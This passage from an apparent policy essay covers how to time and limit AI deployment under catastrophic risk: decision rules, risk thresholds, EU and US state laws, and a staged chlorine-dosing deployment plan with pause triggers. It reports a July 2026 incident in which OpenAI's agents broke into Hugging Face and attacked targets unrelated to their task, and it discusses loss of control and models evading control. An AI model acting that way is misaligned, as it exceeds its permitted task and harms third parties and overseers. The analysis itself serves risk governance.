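Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders seem to have prevented mass attacks in the first week partly by reducing exposure, which well-run organisations can do at short notice but a small business with an unattended website usually can't. This is only one case, and a flaw that attackers found first and used quietly would not have produced a similar news story.

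Staged release works best for software because software can be repaired quickly. If a model reveals a new way to make a virus more dangerous, nobody can immunize the public against it in 55 days. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public.

### Slow adoption may leave time

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that extinction forecasts are reliable enough for policy, are more optimistic about how much time there is to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but organisations have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. Adoption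 is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so society gets time to notice problems and build defences. On this view, governments should focus on making institutions resilient rather than on restricting AI.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. Tewari cites recent surveys that found rapid but very uneven adoption across companies. If caution and paperwork already hold back the riskiest uses in some sectors, companies there may not be adopting AI much faster than Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal path.

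Average adoption is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because attackers can use AI against organisations that haven't adopted it. AI companies also adopt their own systems long before anyone else does. And OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users show that software spreads much faster than electric motors did when people already own the device it runs on. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI won't run most power stations within a few years, so there is time to set rules for that use, but there is much less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on power stations.

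### The risk before release

Staging a release does nothing about harm that begins earlier, when a laboratory uses a model for its own research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't be disastrous, even if AI does most of the safety work. If so, the window that matters is the time between generations, which the public may never see.

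Amodei thinks this time is shrinking. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. He also writes that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

However, slowing down reduces the total danger from AI only if researchers use the extra time to make the models safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A company that merely takes twice as long to make the same advances faces the same danger from creating the models and more months of danger from using them.

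Gan works through a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to surpassing top experts at virtually everything. Without new safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the regulator allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The scenario takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can add 12 months of delay before a rival catches up, which gives 30 months. The company can therefore meet both the danger limit and the 30-month limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

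Under one plan that meets both limits, the company works only on safety and then resumes development. The chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of how much depends on that unknown. If safety research is much less productive than assumed, a one-year delay cannot lower the risk to 8%.

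### Competition and the missing year

Competition can close a window even when everyone knows about it. If the company in the earlier example of irreversible deployment would bear only a quarter of the 200 in damage, deploying at once is worth 10 + 10 − 10% × 50, or 15, to the company but nothing to society. Waiting is worth 9, or only 3.6 if a rival would take 60% of the customers in the meantime. With such a rival, a manager who wants to wait has to explain why the company should give up 11.4.

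In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the present race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slower pace, but Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race at the time. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everybody slows down together. That is a good reason to have someone else set and check the pace, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

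One remedy would be to make the company legally liable for all the damage. In the example, deploying at once would then be worth nothing to the company, and waiting would be the better choice even if a rival took 60% of its customers. Liability can't do this for the largest catastrophes, because the company would go bankrupt before paying in full, or the country harmed would be destroyed and unable to sue. The rule has to apply before deployment in those cases.

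Competition hasn't prevented every delay. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was shelved. But giving up a month is much easier than giving up a year, and a lead of four to eight months limits how long one country can wait alone without falling behind. The claim that competition closes the window is therefore strongest for long, one-sided pauses and weak for measures that take little time, such as a separate alarm or a limit on what an agent may do without approval.

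### Dependence that nobody decides on

A window can also close without any dramatic decision. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises work by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on, even if no AI system seizes power. AI replaces workers, so the economy depends less on human labour. AI also produces more and more of the culture people consume, and governments rely on it increasingly until officials and voters have little part in decisions.

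Each step may look sensible and reversible. If an agency hands over a tenth of its remaining human decisions to AI every year, then after ten years people will make only 35% of the decisions they used to make (0.9¹⁰). A risk assessment of any single year's step would probably have approved it. By the end, hardly anyone may remember how to make the other 65%.

Jedlička objects that such stories include the forces that push people towards dependence but leave out how people notice, organise and resist, perhaps even before AI has the effects they fear. The objection is convincing about job losses, which are visible and give people an obvious reason to protest. It is less convincing about lost skills, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell within months and their patients could hardly have known.

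Someone has to look for that kind of change deliberately. An organisation can work without AI for one day every few months and record how much it completes and how many mistakes it makes. If the results get worse each time, it has found the problem while it still employs people who can fix it.

### Can a warning event reopen the window?

A warning event is a failure that draws attention to a larger danger without causing a catastrophe. One example, according to Amodei, is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he doesn't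 give a probability.

The incident helped change at least one company's policy, since Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. A White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry, and the United States and China have set up their channel for reporting incidents. All this happened within months, but in November Amodei was still presenting only an early outline of possible legislation.

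For some dangers, a smaller event will probably come first and serve as a warning. If AI-driven cyber losses follow the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 0.65, only about one in twenty events that cost $1 billion or more will reach $100 billion, so the first such event would very likely fall short of a catastrophe. We can't count on a similar warning for a stolen model or an engineered virus that spreads easily, because a small version may not exist.

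A warning also can't restore what people have already given up. It may persuade a bank's directors that they rely too heavily on AI, but it won't bring back the staff who knew the old system. A warning is much more useful while the alternative to AI still works.

The thalidomide disaster shows how much preparation matters. The drug caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, and Eguiluz and colleagues describe how it led the United States to require rigorous trials of new medicines. Most of the victims were in other countries. An American official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety, and while she waited, doctors elsewhere discovered the harm. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a drug bill, which had stalled. When the news broke in 1962, Congress could amend his bill instead of drafting a new one, and it passed the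 law within months.

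## Deciding how far to deploy

As with the $1 billion safeguard considered earlier, someone deciding whether to restrict an AI system only needs to know whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify the cost. Suppose a restriction would cost $5 billion and remove 80% of the risk of an event that would do $1 trillion in damage. The restriction pays for itself if the event is likelier than the break-even probability:

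break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss) = 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.625%

Forecasts of 1%, 4% and 15% differ by up to a factor of fifteen, but the restriction is the better choice under all three because each exceeds 0.625%. Disagreement between forecasters affects the decision only if some forecasts are above that threshold and others below it, so that is when more research on the probability is worth paying for.

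The other numbers deserve as much scrutiny as the probability. If attackers can switch to an open-weight model, the restriction might remove only 20% of the risk, which would raise the break-even probability to 2.5%. The cost has to include the benefits that people lose, such as protection from attacks that the system would have stopped.

A very cheap precaution can be worthwhile even when the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Spending $1 million to halve the same risk pays off if its probability is above 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks below one in 100,000 a year. That cut-off would exclude a risk of one in 500,000, however little the precaution cost.

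### Three decision rules

When forecasts fall on both sides of the line, the choice can depend on the decision rule. In this invented example, a government has three options for an AI system. Full deployment costs nothing. Deploying with limits costs $5 billion and removes 80% of the risk. Not deploying costs $20 billion in lost benefits but removes all the risk. Forecasters disagree about whether the chance of a $1 trillion loss is 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Each cell is the option's cost plus the remaining expected damage, in billions of dollars.

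| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Deploy with limits | 5.2 | 7 | 25 |
| Keep it out | 20 | 20 | 20 |

To minimise expected loss, the government weights each column by how likely it thinks that column is to be right. With weights of 85%, 14% and 1%, the options cost $3.25 billion, $5.65 billion and $20 billion on average, so it deploys fully. This rule uses everything the government believes about the odds, and it gives the best average result over many separate decisions. But the weights may be little more than guesses. Moving four percentage points from the first column to the last makes limits the better choice, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. A good average also matters little if a single loss is too large to recover from.

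The least-regret rule needs no weights. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same column. Full deployment has a regret of 80 in the last column, keeping the system out has a regret of 19 in the first, and limits never exceed 5, so the government chooses limits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the rule as one of the main ways to choose when no option is best in every case, and calls situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting".

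Least regret is a different rule from choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means not deploying the system, though people sometimes confuse the two. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes least regret as the less conservative rule.

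Least regret still gives a far-fetched column as much influence as a likely one, so whoever draws up the table has a lot of power. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the new option costs $50 billion in the first two columns and nothing in the last. The government would never pick it, because its largest regret is $49 billion. But adding it raises the largest regret of limits to $25 billion and that of keeping the system out to only $20 billion, so the rule now favours keeping the system out.

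A government that wants a robust choice looks for an option that is acceptable in every column. If it can't accept an expected cost above $20 billion, only keeping the system out qualifies. This approach suits an organisation with a real ceiling on costs, such as a fixed emergency budget. If the ceiling is arbitrary, the choice is too, because deploying with limits would also qualify if the ceiling were $25 billion.

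Robust decision making uses this test to improve the plan, whereas the other two rules only choose from the existing list. Analysts run a plan through many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. Here, limits fail only in the last column. Suppose better monitoring and a rehearsed withdrawal cost another $1 billion and raise the share of risk removed to 90%. The expected costs are then $6.1 billion, $7 billion and $16 billion, all of which are acceptable and cheaper than keeping the system out. Robust decision making still misses scenarios that nobody has thought of.

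The rules may give different answers less often than this table suggests. Mengesha and colleagues applied five rules to their pilot ratings of what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. Most produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception, which counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, ranked containing a deployed model first. If the pattern holds, governments can start some preparations before they agree on how cautious to be.

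A government can also combine rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures, using averages for the uncertain numbers within each model and least regret across the models. An AI forecaster could use expected loss for power cuts, where records are good, and least regret for rival theories of how fast AI will improve. If all the rules favour the same option, the government can act on it. If they don't, it should find out which column causes the disagreement and look for a better option before arguing about which rule is right.

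### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and harm above which deployment is not allowed. For example, an AI model might be allowed to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, at which a company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. They are easier to apply because a company can test what a model can do but can't test how many people will try to misuse it.

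A capability threshold doesn't show how strong the safeguards need to be. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, a hypothetical AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. To meet the limit of 0.1 points, safeguards would have to stop 89% of attackers from getting the AI's help. Safeguards that stopped 70% would leave an increase of 0.27 points, almost three times the limit, yet they might satisfy a company policy that requires only "strong safeguards".

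Risk thresholds have the opposite problem, because Righetti's estimates of the risk with AI range so widely that a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether an AI model meets the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought together experts to discuss common standards, favours numerical tiers that connect capabilities to expected harm, with systematic qualitative modelling where reliable numbers aren't available. A regulator could set the acceptable risk, use a risk model to work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk within that limit, and have companies test for those.

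*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, recognisable as OpenAI's from 2025, that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets no acceptable probability for such harm, and the assessors scored it 10% on that criterion.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards. Companies often leave out a safety margin and tend to judge each risk separately. A company that accepts ten independent risks of 0.1% each may not notice that it has accepted a total risk of about 1%.

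### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act is binding, and companies can choose to sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers.

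*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how signatories must manage large-scale risks from their most advanced models. A developer must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. This rule also covers models that a company uses only internally.

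Signatories must also forecast when they will reach the next tier and list foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. Outside forecasters could use both if companies published them, but the Code allows companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but has to do so in advance. Deciding in advance makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch, though a company can still choose a lax standard at the start.

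The EU is regulating the most advanced AI models before it regulates many of the deployments that determine how dangerous those models are. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, including safety components in critical infrastructure, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

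New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, alongside California's SB 53. As of early December 2026, companies can register in New York but don't yet have to report incidents there. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework if their models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through a model helping with a weapon or evading control.

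| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 |
| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | None, the company decides | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
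| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while a first fine in New York would be less than half an hour's revenue. A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027. It will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

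*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends transparency as the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, but New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. Although officials will be able to learn from the reports, outside forecasters who need them to calculate base rates may never see them.

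### Why aviation's limit transfers poorly

Aviation has a numerical limit on risk, which AI laws lack. Any failure that could destroy an airliner must be unlikely enough to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the regulator sets this limit, not the manufacturers.

Aviation regulators derived their limit for each type of catastrophic failure from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

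Nobody has a record of AI-driven catastrophes comparable to aviation's record of crashes, and it is unclear what the AI equivalent of a flight hour would be. If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users each spent an hour a week with its models, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow more than one a week. A plane crash also usually kills at most a few hundred people, while the worst AI-driven catastrophes have no such limit.

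Testing is no easier, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one per billion hours. Those users would reach that total in less than three weeks, but the result would be weak evidence about the risk from a skilled attacker or next month's model. Aircraft engineers instead combine known failure rates for separate parts, but that method doesn't work for a neural network.

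A more useful aviation rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine firm guarantees like this one with probability estimates, and they argue that AI models are too opaque to provide such guarantees. The equipment around a model can sometimes provide them. If a chlorine pump is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, customers are safe from an overdose however badly the model fails.

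### A deployment plan

In this invented plan, a company with 20 water plants wants an AI system to set chlorine doses every five minutes.

| Stage | What the system may do | What the company needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three months, one plant | Read sensors and suggest doses, which staff set | No dangerous suggestions |
| 2. Six months, one plant | Change doses by up to 10%, with a separate sensor blocking unsafe ones | No unexplained blocks, and a successful switch-off |
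| 3. One year, five plants | Set any dose within the legal range, with the same sensor | A successful switch-off at all five plants at once |
| 4. At most ten plants | The same | A yearly review, with other plants on a different system |

The first stage produces about 26,000 suggestions. If the system misreads a number once in 10,000 tries, the company should expect to see two or three misreads, with only a 7% chance of seeing none. Three months is therefore long enough to detect that error rate, but not one much lower.

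The plan has to include triggers for pausing or withdrawing the system. Here, a plant pauses the system if the sensor blocks three or more doses in a week. At the expected rate of about ten blocks a year, this would happen by chance roughly once every 19 years at each plant. If the error rate rose tenfold, the plant would pause the system after about three weeks on average. A trigger of one block a week would be faster, but it would go off about ten times a year at the expected rate, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

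The company withdraws the system entirely if an unsafe dose reaches customers or if someone discovers the system has access that the plan doesn't list. If the supplier replaces the model, the company returns to the first stage.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. The plan should therefore name one person who can order a pause without anyone's approval, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the project. If the evidence is unclear, the system stays off until someone shows that it is safe to restart. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise argues that thresholds mean little unless they lead to definite action.

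Staff also need to practise withdrawal under realistic conditions. If the company has enough trained people to run four plants by hand, it could pass a test at one plant every month and still be unable to run six plants if a flaw in the shared model forced it to switch the model off at ten. The drill at the end of the third stage would reveal the problem while only five plants depend on the system. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, a company needs much stronger evidence before releasing one.

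Finally, the company keeps a forecast log. Before each stage, staff record the probability of events such as a pause, a failed drill or a blocked dose, along with their reasons. They score each forecast once the outcome is known and revise those still open. Most entries should concern small events, because catastrophes are so rare that a log of them alone would take too long to score.

The log can also help set the safety margin, because the EU Code tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose staff gave 40 unrelated events a 5% chance each, and six of them happened. If the forecasts were accurate, that many would happen little more than 1% of the time. The company could respond by tripling its other 5% estimates before comparing them with a limit. The same correction may not work for catastrophes, which may have quite different causes.

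### A reviewer's checklist

Few forecasts or plans will do well on every question below. A forecast that doesn't define the event, or a plan with an untested withdrawal procedure, should go back to its author whatever its other merits.

1. What exactly counts as the event, by what date, and who will decide whether it happened?
2. Does the probability depend on a condition, such as rapid AI progress, that the summary leaves out?
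3. Which reference classes did the forecaster try, and how much did the estimate change between them?
4. Did the experts answer privately before they saw anyone else's figures, and who declined to take part?
5. If the estimate multiplies several steps, does each step assume that the earlier ones succeeded? Which routes to the harm are missing?
6. Does the evidence come from current AI models, or from models that are a year old?
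7. Does the forecast describe this deployment, with the same access, permissions and human checks? How many other organisations rely on the same model?
8. What is the break-even probability, and do the forecasts fall on both sides of it?
9. Would another decision rule lead to a different choice, and which scenario makes the difference?
10. Who chose the acceptable level of risk, and did they choose it before seeing the test results?
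11. Who can order a pause, and what would it cost them personally?
12. When did staff last switch the system off, how long did it take, and did they do it everywhere at once?
13. How accurate were the forecaster's earlier predictions, and what evidence would change this one?
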